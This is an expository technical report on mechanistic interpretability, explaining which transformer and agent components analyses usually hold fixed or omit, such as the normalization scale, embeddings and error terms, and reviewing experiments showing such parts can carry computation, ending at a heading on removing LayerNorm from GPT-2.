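# Hidden computation in the parts of AI systems that interpretability analyses leave out

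## Which parts do interpretability analyses leave out, and why?

Interpretability researchers look inside trained AI models to explain their outputs. The most detailed branch of this research, mechanistic interpretability, uses a network's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the numbers it computes on a particular input) to try to recover the algorithm the network runs. Most of this work concerns transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and concentrates on the layers that form their main path. These are attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position separately.

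A side component is any part of an AI system that can change the output but that a given analysis leaves out or holds fixed, so whether a part counts as one depends on the analysis. The table of word vectors at a model's input is a side component in one study and the subject of another, and even the MLP layers are side components when a study leaves them out.

### One token through a transformer

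A tokenizer, an ordinary program with a fixed vocabulary, first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation. The splits are not always where a reader would expect; *PatchLens* (2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token has a number that identifies its row in the embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector per vocabulary entry. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, adds a second vector for the token's position.

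The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries information between all the layers.

Before a layer reads from the stream, a normalization step rescales the vector. The version in GPT-2 is LayerNorm:

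$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

Layer normalization subtracts the mean μ of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ and adds a learned bias β. Llama 2 and many other models use RMSNorm, which omits the mean subtraction and the bias and divides by the root mean square. In both versions, the divisor is called the normalization scale, and the model recomputes it for each vector. GPT-2 small has 25 normalization steps, two in each block and one at the end.

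An attention head compares the current position with itself and every earlier one. This produces an attention pattern, a set of weights that add up to one, which the head uses to mix information from those positions into the current one. Researchers call the part that compares positions the QK (query-key) circuit and the part that copies information the OV (output-value) circuit. The MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Attention and MLP layers both add their results back into the residual stream.

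After the last block the model normalizes once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives a logit for every vocabulary entry, the score a token has before scores become probabilities. A sampler draws one token from the probabilities, the token joins the text, and the next pass begins. For a model with RMSNorm the final readout fits on one line:

$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{\sigma(z)}\Big(e + \sum_{l}(a_l + m_l)\Big)\,G\,W_U$$

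Here $e$ is the embedding, $a_l$ and $m_l$ are what the attention and MLP layers of block $l$ add, $z$ is the whole sum in the large brackets, and $G$ holds the gains. Everything in the equation is a plain sum except σ(z), which depends on all the terms at once.

### From the model to the agent

In an agent, this machinery sits inside a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and control logic that call the model, pass it information and act on its output. The scaffold may search a retrieval store (documents, records or notes outside the weights) and add what it finds to the prompt. It may also run tools such as a browser or a code interpreter and feed their results back to the model. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loops, in which outputs become later inputs and tool results change the context. An explanation of one forward pass therefore covers only one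 step of a longer computation, much of which runs in ordinary programs that have no activations to inspect.

### What the common methods measure

Circuit analysis looks for a small subgraph of the model that accounts for one behavior. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, the model gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one. The circuit has 26 attention heads, which detect the repeated name, suppress attention to it and copy the other name to the output.

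Researchers find and test circuits by interfering with the model while it runs. Ablation switches a component off, or replaces its output with an average or with its output on another input, to see what changes. Activation patching uses the same operation to find out what information an activation carries. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which researchers run the model on "The capital of France is", store its activations, and then run it on "The capital of Germany is" with one activation swapped for the stored one. If the answer moves toward "Paris", the swapped activation carried information about the country.

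Direct logit attribution does not require intervening on the model. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues write a component's contribution to token $w$ as $f^c(x)\,W_{U[:,w]}$, the vector the component writes multiplied by the unembedding column for that token. The formula leaves out the final normalization, which the primer handles separately by holding its scale, σ, constant. This report calls that simplification the frozen scale.

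A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train to rebuild an activation vector from a few entries of a large dictionary, hoping that each entry matches a recognizable concept. It shows what information is present at one site. Researchers need a separate intervention to establish whether later layers use that information.

Ablation and direct logit attribution can disagree about the same component because they measure different quantities, both defined in *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023). Ablation measures the total effect, which is the change in output when one alters the component and lets everything downstream react. Direct logit attribution approximates the direct effect, provided the normalization scale stays frozen. The direct effect is the change in output when one alters the component and holds everything else at its original value, so that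 the change reaches the output only by the direct path.

In a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model answering factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect on the output, even though ablation also deprives later layers of input they may need. When they ablated one attention layer, a later layer often compensated for part of the loss, and late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these reactions restored about 70% of the lost logit. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing. A small direct effect is also weak evidence, because ablating early layers did large total damage although those layers had almost no direct effect. The same is likely true of anything that acts at the input, such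 as an embedding.

### Five ways a part drops out

All of these methods require researchers to hold some part of the system fixed, usually for a good reason. They may freeze the part as a constant, fold it into neighboring weights, average it away by ablation, or collect it in an error term. They may also never examine a part because it lies outside the model files.

Researchers freeze σ, the standard deviation in layer norm, because they need a linear decomposition. They can divide credit for an output among many components only if the output is a sum of the components' contributions, and computing σ breaks that sum. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) explicitly treat the standard deviation as a constant and note that the practice is widespread. Freezing doesn't change the result on the run being analysed,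 since the frozen value is the one the model computed, but it leaves out how the scale would have changed if some component had written something else. The assumption is also easy to overlook. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes the final layer norm in its output formula and then calls the logit a linear function of the summed layer outputs, which is true only with the scale frozen.

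*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show how active features in a model influence one another and the output on one prompt. The graphs leave out how the model computes its attention patterns. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model answers "Sally", and the graph traces that answer to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came right after "Aunt". The team reported many prompts on which this gap made the graphs "essentially useless". Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled much of the gap by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. The method still linearizes any normalization step that comes before the attention computation.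 Attribution graphs remain in use, for example in *CodeCircuit* (2026), which applies them to judging whether model-written code is correct.

Folding is mostly harmless algebra. A layer that reads from the stream computes $\mathrm{LN}(x)W + b$, and one can multiply the gains γ into $W$ and absorb β into $b$ without changing any output, which leaves the analyst fewer objects to track. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, points out that after folding, LayerNorm and RMSNorm both reduce to a division by σ. That division cannot go into fixed weights unless one freezes it as well, which is why Elhage and colleagues qualify their own version with the phrase "up to a variable scaling". Even the exact part of folding can obscure where a change occurred. If further training had changed only the gains, the change would appear to be in the next layer's weights.

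Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit by replacing the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. Setting the outputs to zero had given them noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a component's average output as a built-in offset. Averaging removes whatever varies between sentences, such as which name a head outputs, but keeps whatever is constant, such as the fact that it outputs a name at all. So the heads outside the circuit still supply that constant information in every test the circuit passes, but the circuit diagram omits their contribution.

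Error terms arise when researchers explain a stand-in for the model. Ameisen and colleagues trained a more readable replacement for the MLP layers, and the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts. To get an exact match on a given prompt, they add back whatever the replacement failed to reproduce. This difference is the error term, which appears in their graph of the model's computation as nodes with no inputs and no interpretation. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had led the model to refuse.

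The remaining parts lie outside the files that hold the weights. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, use sparse autoencoders and simple classifiers to read an agent's internal state before each action, and infer whether the agent needs a tool and how risky the next call is. Their method covers the decision to call a tool, but studying what the tool then does, and how its result affects the next prompt, would need other instruments. In practice, analyses leave these parts out because interpretability methods operate on weights and activations, and researchers have mostly developed them on problems where nothing outside the model changes. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a full mechanistic understanding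 of long-running agents as far beyond current capabilities.

### Overlooked, displaced and assigned computation

Suppose a side component does turn out to carry behavior. It matters how the computation got there, because different histories call for different evidence.

Overlooked computation was always in the part that the analysis left out, but nobody noticed it. Assigned computation is there because the designers put it there, as when they give an agent a database so that it doesn't have to memorize the records. To detect either kind, it is enough to change that part of the finished system, keep the rest the same, and see whether the behavior changes. Assigned computation needs this test too, because a system may not use the part as its designers intended; an agent with a database may still answer from its weights.

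Computation is displaced when a constraint elsewhere in the system causes it to move into the part an analysis leaves out. For example, a developer might restrict the MLP layers to make them easier to read, and training might then shift some of their computation into unrestricted parts. No test of the finished system alone can establish this, because the result would be the same if the computation had always been there. Showing displacement requires comparing versions of the system with and without the constraint and finding that the unrestricted part does more of the computation when the constraint is present.

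The same two criteria apply to all three kinds. A side component matters for a behavior if changing that component alone changes the behavior. An analysis is incomplete if its account would stay the same despite such a change.

The account of the name-completion circuit covers 26 attention heads. In all their main experiments, Wang and colleagues left the MLPs, layer norms and embeddings intact. In a separate check, they knocked out every MLP after the first, and the model could no longer do the task. The account does not predict this failure, so it is incomplete on this point, and the paper leaves the role of the MLPs to future work. The check does not show that the MLPs do anything specific to names, because removing eleven of a model's twelve MLP layers would probably wreck most of its abilities. Whether the account counts as incomplete also depends on whether a component is a single layer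 or a group of layers. When the team knocked out the MLPs one at a time, performance stayed good for every layer except the first, so a test of single layers would have suggested that the model needed none of the other eleven.

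## How much can a part that looks inert compute?

Analysts often leave out a part, such as a rounding step, a gain or a table of input vectors, because they assume it is too simple to produce a behavior. This assumption is hard to check in an ordinary model because the attention and MLP layers do so much at the same time. Some researchers have checked it by removing or freezing the parts that normally do the computation, training or evolving whatever is left, and measuring how well the system performs.

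### Linear networks that compute with rounding error

Neural networks alternate linear layers with a nonlinear activation function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. In exact arithmetic, linear layers with no activation function between them collapse into one, since $W_2(W_1x) = (W_2W_1)x$, so depth adds nothing. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) showed that this collapse can fail in the floating-point arithmetic computers use.

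The float32 format spends one bit on the sign, 8 on the exponent and 23 on the fraction. Its smallest normal positive number is $2^{-126}$, about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$, which the post calls min. The next number up is only $2^{-149}$ larger, so the gap between zero and min is $2^{23}$ times as wide as the gap just above min. (The post gives the factor as $2^{20}$, which does not fit the 23 fraction bits it states.) Computers can fill the wide gap with less precise values called denormals. TensorFlow, the library OpenAI used, switched these off for its own operations, but the GPU's matrix multiplication kept them. Where denormals are off, any result smaller than min becomes zero, which is called underflow.

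The post works through an example with $a = 0.4\,\text{min}$, $b = 0.5\,\text{min}$ and $c = 1/\text{min}$:

$$(a+b)\times c = (0+0)\times c = 0 \qquad\qquad a\times c + b\times c = 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9$$

In exact arithmetic both are 0.9. On the left, the numbers are added while they are still so small that the addition discards them. On the right, the multiplications first bring them into the normal range. The example depends on which operations discard denormals. Both $a$ and $b$ start below min, so the multiplication has to read them intact, as a GPU matrix multiplication would. Another example in the post avoids this dependence by starting from the normal numbers 2.5 min, −1.6 min and 1 min, whose correct sum is 1.9 min. Adding the first two first gives 0.9 min, which underflows, so the total is 1 min. Adding the last two first gives −0.6 min, which also underflows, so the total is 2.5 min.

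OpenAI built a network with three linear layers and no activation functions to classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The code divides the hidden values by $2^{125}$ and multiplies the output by $2^{125}$ at the end, which keeps everything in between close to min. One can work out what this does to a hidden unit. A value $u$ underflows when $|u|/2^{125} < 2^{-126}$, so in ordinary units the machine applies

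$$f(u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |u| < \tfrac12 \\ u & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

That is a crude activation function, and it appears nowhere in the code.

Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, cannot find it. The software computes gradients by applying a rule of calculus to each operation as written, and the rule for dividing by a constant contains no term for underflow. The gradient therefore describes the linear network in the code, which differs from the function the machine runs. Evolution strategies need no such rules. They add random noise to the parameters, run the network, score the result and move the parameters toward the noise that scored well. In the form that Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, use, with $\mu$ for the current parameters, $s$ for the size of the noise and $F$ for the score, the update direction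 is

$$\frac{1}{s}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[\,v\,F(\mu + s v)\,\big].$$

The formula uses only the score, which comes from running the network on the actual machine. So anything that changes the network's output, including underflow, can affect the search.

With backpropagation, the linear network reached 94% accuracy on the training images and 92% on the test images. With evolution strategies and the tiny hidden values, it reached over 99% on the training images and 96.7% on the test images. A weakness of this comparison is that it changes both the search method and the number scale. Still, a truly linear network can only separate classes with flat boundaries, whatever method trains it, so OpenAI's explanation that the search exploited underflow is probably right. The post doesn't report running the evolved weights in arithmetic without underflow, which would have tested the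 explanation directly because the advantage should then disappear.

Underflow is an extreme case of rounding, and rounding happens at every scale. A 2025 blog post, *Non-linearities in floating point arithmetic*, describes how the programmer Tom 7 also used ordinary rounding to train networks whose activation function was linear on paper. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that a floating-point network with no nonlinear activation function can exactly match any target function on inputs between −1 and 1, once the target is rounded to floating-point values. Over the real numbers, the same network could only compute a linear map plus a constant. They proved only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. The proof also assumes that the machine adds numbers from left to right, whereas GPUs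 add in orders that depend on the hardware. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, removed that assumption for ReLU and many other common activation functions, but not for the purely linear case.

Sarkar and colleagues, including Jakob Foerster, who wrote the OpenAI post, applied the idea to language models. They trained a small recurrent model that works entirely in integers. It has no activation functions because the designers relied on 8-bit integers clipping at ±127 for nonlinearity. The clipping is therefore assigned computation, in a part most analyses would treat as a storage format. The model predicted text at 3.40 bits per byte (lower is better), against 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation, though it needed about 180 times the GPU-hours. It's hard to say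 how much the clipping contributed to this result, because the model also divides by a normalization scale and multiplies values together in its gates, and both operations are nonlinear.

### A circuit that needed its unconnected cells

The same thing had happened in hardware two decades earlier. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) worked with an FPGA, a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by loading a new configuration. He used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, configured by 1,800 bits, and wanted a circuit that would output a steady 5 volts for one of two square-wave tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and 0 volts for the other. The circuit had no clock or external timing parts, and each cell passed on its signal in under 5 nanoseconds, so the circuit had to distinguish periods tens of thousands of times longer than the delay of any cell.

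Thompson started from 50 random configurations. A genetic algorithm loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored the difference in average output voltage between the two frequencies. It then kept the best configuration for the next generation and bred the other 49 from the better scorers by recombination and mutation. None of the original 50 had any ability at the task, and the top scorer put out 5 volts for both tones. At generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone.

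Thompson then traced the winning circuit's wires and found that only about half of the circuit had any path to the output. He also ablated cells by clamping their outputs to constants. After he had clamped every cell he could without harming the circuit's behavior, 32 cells remained, and some of them had no path to the output. Clamping one of these in the top-left corner caused stray pulses or a short delay. Clamping another at the bottom right ruined the behavior, although its output went nowhere. Thompson suspected that these cells acted through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish the cause.

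Wire tracing alone would have ruled out those cells as part of the computation. Automatic clamping nearly ruled out some of them too, because each had an effect too small for the test to register. The damage became noticeable only when several were clamped together, and Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for minutes at a time to see it. The MLP layers in the name-completion study posed a similar problem, because most looked dispensable when removed one at a time, but removing them together made the model fail the task.

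The circuit also depended on conditions that aren't recorded in a configuration file. It worked across the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but began to make errors when Thompson heated or cooled the chip further. When he loaded the same configuration into a different region of the chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population did almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored full performance.

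### Training only the gains and biases

Gains and biases are learned parameters, so researchers can train them alone with ordinary gradient descent. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) froze every other weight in image-recognition networks at a random value and trained only BatchNorm's gain γ and bias β. These are like LayerNorm's gain and bias, but BatchNorm normalizes each feature using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples.

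On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a 110-layer network reached 69.5% accuracy when only its gains and biases were trained. Guessing gives 10%, and full training gave 93.3%. The gains and biases made up 8,300 of the network's 1.7 million parameters. Accuracy rose with depth, reaching 82% at 866 layers. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the correct label was among a 200-layer network's top five guesses 32% of the time. As a control, the team kept the number of trained parameters the same but trained two randomly chosen weights per channel instead of the gains and biases. Accuracy was 56% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet, so the position of the gains and biases in the network matters as well as their number.

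Much of the gains' effect is to select among random features. In the 110-layer network, 27% of the gains ended up within 0.01 of zero, which almost switches off the corresponding features. Setting these gains to exactly zero did not change accuracy. The trained parameters were therefore selecting and weighting features that the frozen random layers computed.

### Random transformers with trained embeddings

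Zhong and Andreas (2024) ran the corresponding experiment on transformers in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*. They froze the attention and MLP layers at their random starting values and trained only the token embeddings, the position embeddings and the unembedding. The four main tasks were addition modulo 199, finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence, adding two ten-digit numbers, and judging whether parentheses balance. For comparison, they fully trained transformers of the same design and an LSTM, an older, recurrent type of network. All the models had two layers. The table gives median test accuracy over ten runs. Width is the number of entries in each residual stream vector, or in the LSTM's hidden state.

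| Task | Embeddings only, width 1024 | Embeddings only, width 16 | Full training, width 1024 | Full training, width 16 | LSTM, width 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Marker lookup | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% | 99.5% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
| Parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

In the parentheses task, Zhong and Andreas trained about 90,000 parameters and left 25 million frozen. An analyst who compared the attention and MLP weights before and after training would find no difference, even though the model had gone from guessing to perfect accuracy. The attention patterns would also look meaningful. On the lookup task, one head linked each value to its marker, and a head in the next layer used that link to fetch the answer, much as in fully trained models.

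An embedding table cannot add numbers by itself, since it only returns stored vectors. Zhong and Andreas call their explanation of the result subspace selection. They propose that a wide random network already contains many computations, each confined to a few directions of its activation space, and that training finds vectors that steer the input into useful directions. This explains why the narrow models failed. It also predicts that random networks will do poorly on tasks that need many directions at once, and Zhong and Andreas found this when they trained the embeddings of a random transformer to imitate another small transformer. The error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 32.

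Random transformers also memorized poorly. Given arbitrary pairings of inputs and outputs, a random transformer of width 128 learned 4.5% of them, while a fully trained one learned 80.5%. Having fewer trainable parameters doesn't fully explain the gap, because each trained parameter stored only 0.41 bits in the random model, compared with 2.88 in the fully trained one. On simple children's stories, a random model of width 512 wrote mostly grammatical but rambling text, with a loss of 2.64. Fully trained models reached losses as low as 1.35, and one of width 32 did about as well as the random model.

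### Capacity and use

These experiments measure a part's capacity, meaning what it can do when a search has little else to work with. They don't test whether a model trained in the ordinary way uses the part for a given behavior. The constraints were severe in every case. OpenAI removed the activation functions and placed the hidden values next to the underflow threshold by hand. Frankle and colleagues trained less than 1% of their networks' parameters. Thompson withheld a clock and rewarded only the output voltage.

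The search method determines which of these results could carry over to ordinary training. Backpropagation has no gradient pointing toward underflow, and activations in normal use lie far above $10^{-38}$, so a language model trained in the usual way is unlikely to compute with underflow. Gains and embeddings, however, receive gradients like any other weight, so ordinary training could use them. Finding out how much trained models do so would require testing those models directly.

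In fully trained networks, Frankle and colleagues found that including γ and β added only 0.5 to 2 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 2 on ImageNet. In the 110-layer network, only 4% of the gains were near zero, compared with 27% when nothing else could learn. By the test for displaced computation, features switch off largely because the other parameters are frozen. The small improvement in accuracy doesn't prove that the gains have no use in trained networks, however, since a network trained without them can learn to compensate elsewhere. As a more direct check, the team altered finished networks by setting every gain below 0.05 to zero. Most fully trained networks kept nearly all their accuracy, but the deepest and widest, which had many small gains, lost some, so those gains still contributed.

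The question is less settled for transformers. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training develops the mechanisms they found in random models or produces entirely different ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests that finding readable features would not answer this. One of its setups reverses Zhong and Andreas's by keeping pretrained embeddings and randomizing all the other weights.

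Backpropagation also protects against exotic computation only as long as developers use no other training method. Sarkar and colleagues have fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter language model with evolution strategies, raising its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to 30%. They propose using the same method on whole systems, including memory modules, calculators and the scaffold around a model, none of which needs to have a gradient. Such training can make use of any part that affects the score, even if the designers didn't think of that part as computing anything.

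## What does normalization compute that a frozen scale misses?

Folding absorbs a normalization step's gains and biases into the next layer, but not its division by the scale, which most analyses freeze. How much the frozen scale misses depends on whether trained models use the division to shape their output.

### Why the division does not fold

Written out in full, LayerNorm and RMSNorm are

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma(x)}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad \sigma(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\textstyle\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2+\epsilon}$$

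$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{r(x)}\odot\gamma,\qquad r(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\textstyle\sum_j x_j^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in $x$, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the divisor above zero.

Suppose the next layer multiplies the result by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying $x$ by the fixed matrix $C = I - \frac1d\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, and applying the gains is the same as multiplying by a matrix $D_\gamma$ with the gains on its diagonal. So for LayerNorm

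$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)\,W+b=\frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\;x\,\big[\,C D_\gamma W\,\big]+\big[\,\beta W+b\,\big].$$

Everything in square brackets is fixed, so we can compute it once and treat it as the layer's new weights and bias. RMSNorm works the same way without $C$ and β.

No fixed matrix can absorb the factor $1/\sigma(x)$. Doubling the input to a fixed matrix doubles the output, but doubling $x$ here also doubles σ, so the normalized vector stays the same (apart from the tiny effect of ε). *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that BatchNorm, the version common in image networks, uses stored averages once training is over, so its division can be folded into fixed weights like the other steps. The paper also notes that the LayerNorm scale connects almost every component to every later one, since anything added to the residual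 stream changes the number by which the next LayerNorm divides the whole vector.

### A neuron that no logit reads

A small example shows what freezing leaves out. Take a residual stream with four entries, a final RMSNorm whose gains are all 1, and a vocabulary of two tokens whose logits are simply the first two entries after normalization. Let $x=(2,0,0,0)$. Then

$$r=\sqrt{4/4}=1,\qquad \text{logits}=(2,0),\qquad p=\frac{e^2}{e^2+1}\approx 0.88$$

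where $p$ is the probability of the top token. Now let a neuron add 3.46 to the fourth entry, which neither logit reads. The squares now sum to about 16, so

$$r=\sqrt{16/4}=2,\qquad \text{logits}=(1,0),\qquad p=\frac{e}{e+1}\approx 0.73.$$

The neuron has lowered the top token's probability by 15 percentage points. Direct logit attribution multiplies what the neuron wrote, (0, 0, 0, 3.46), by the unembedding column for each token. Both columns have a zero in the fourth place, so the neuron's measured contribution is zero, whatever value the analyst froze the scale at. The contributions still add up to the correct logits. With the scale frozen at 2, the component that wrote the first entry is credited with a logit of 1, but the attribution doesn't show that it would have been 2 without the neuron.

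Dividing all the logits by the same number works like raising the sampling temperature: the order of the tokens stays the same and the gaps between them shrink. The neuron therefore lowers the model's confidence without changing its top choice. (In a model with LayerNorm, the folded bias adds a fixed amount to each logit that the division doesn't touch, so the order can change slightly.)

### Entropy neurons

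Trained language models contain neurons that work like this. A neuron is one entry in an MLP's hidden layer, and it adds a fixed vector, its output weights, multiplied by its activation to the residual stream. Researchers noticed neurons in GPT-2's last layer that had very large output weights but little effect on particular logits. They named them entropy neurons because changing their activations changed the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over tokens. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues later worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

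They reasoned that the large weights must be useful. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training, so a neuron is unlikely to keep them unless they lower the loss, which is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Because no layer follows the last MLP, its neurons can affect the output only through the final normalization and the unembedding. If one of these neurons barely changes the logits directly, the only other way it can affect them is through the normalization scale.

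The team then looked for directions that the unembedding ignores, like the fourth entry in the example. They used a singular value decomposition, which sorts the directions of the residual stream by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them. GPT-2 Small's unembedding maps 768 directions to 50,257 logits, but its singular values drop sharply to almost zero near number 755. A component can therefore write in about a dozen directions without changing the logits much, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions.

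To measure the effect of the scale, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activation $n_i$ of neuron $i$ with its average $\bar n_i$. If $w_i$ is the neuron's output vector and $x$ the final residual vector, the altered vector is $x' = x + (\bar n_i - n_i)\,w_i$. With $L$ for the loss, the total effect and the direct effect are

$$\mathrm{TE}_i=\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,L\big(\mathrm{LN}(x)W_U\big)-L\big(\mathrm{LN}(x')W_U\big)\Big|$$

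$$\mathrm{DE}_i=\mathbb{E}\,\bigg|\,L\big(\mathrm{LN}(x)W_U\big)-L\Big(\Big(\frac{x'-\mu(x')}{\sigma(x)}\odot\gamma+\beta\Big)W_U\Big)\bigg|$$

The formulas for the total and direct effects differ only in the divisor. The total effect uses the scale that the model recomputes from the altered vector, and the direct effect uses the scale from the original run. The share of a neuron's effect that goes through the scale is $1-\mathrm{DE}_i/\mathrm{TE}_i$.

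The team compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen neurons from the same layer, on 25,600 tokens of web text. For the random neurons, the direct and total effects did not differ significantly, so freezing the scale would have made little difference. For the entropy neurons, the gap was large, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in every family they tested: GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B (from a set of open research models), Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. About 80% of the neurons' effect came through the scale in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% did in Pythia and Gemma. The difference may come from training settings. Of two versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training,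 had a more pronounced set of ignored directions. The team didn't test whether the dropout model also had stronger entropy neurons.

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small shows what the mechanism is for. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped its activation from rising above its average, the model's loss fell slightly on tokens it had predicted correctly and rose on tokens where it had been confidently wrong. So the neuron normally raises the loss a little when the model is right and reduces it when the model is confidently wrong.

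The neuron is especially active when text repeats. When the team gave the model a sequence of 100 tokens twice in a row, the model became very confident during the repeat, because its induction heads could predict the next token by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. Suppressing the neuron's activation during the repeat lowered the output entropy by up to 70%. In ordinary web text with repeated six-token passages, the reduction was up to 20%. When the team forced one induction head to attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. The mechanism therefore runs from attention heads to an MLP neuron, which affects the output through the normalization scale. A circuit diagram drawn with the scale frozen could include the heads and the neuron, but it would show almost no connection from the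 neuron to the output.

This is overlooked computation by the criteria set out earlier. Changing only how the model computes the scale removes most of these neurons' effect in several models. Models can also control confidence without the scale. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that act directly on the logits, shifting them toward or away from each token's overall frequency in text.

### Ablation changes the scale too

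The scale also affects what researchers see when they switch off, or ablate, a component. McGrath and colleagues had found that later layers partly make up for an ablated layer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this compensation, called self-repair, in single attention heads on a million tokens of ordinary training text. They define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

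They expected attention and MLP layers to account for nearly all self-repair. But when they ablated a head and froze everything downstream except the final normalization scale, the model still recovered a noticeable part of the lost logit. They estimate that the scale accounts for "possibly 30%" of self-repair.

The reason is arithmetic. Write $S$ for the scale before ablation, $S'$ for the scale after it, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ for the change in the head's direct contribution. With everything else frozen,

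$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and ablation reduces the scale so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50. The 2% change in scale offsets almost two fifths of the loss because it multiplies the whole logit, not just the head's contribution.

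This repairs damage only if ablation makes the scale smaller. Rushing and Nanda suggest that it usually does because components that promote the right token tend to write in similar directions. Removing one shortens the vector, and its replacement is unlikely to align as well with the others. They tested this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens on which the head contributed most. The scale shrank on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% with its average output, and on all of them with zeros. They chose this head because it shows the effect well, so the percentages may not be typical.

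In Pythia models, the attention and MLP layers of a block read the same input in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after a last-layer head, and any self-repair must come from its scale. For another head in that layer, replacing the output with zeros could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been helping. A researcher looking only at the ablation result might conclude that the head was harmful, or that a later component had compensated for its removal. The amount of self-repair also varied greatly from token to token, so adding a fixed percentage to every ablation result cannot correct for it.

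### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

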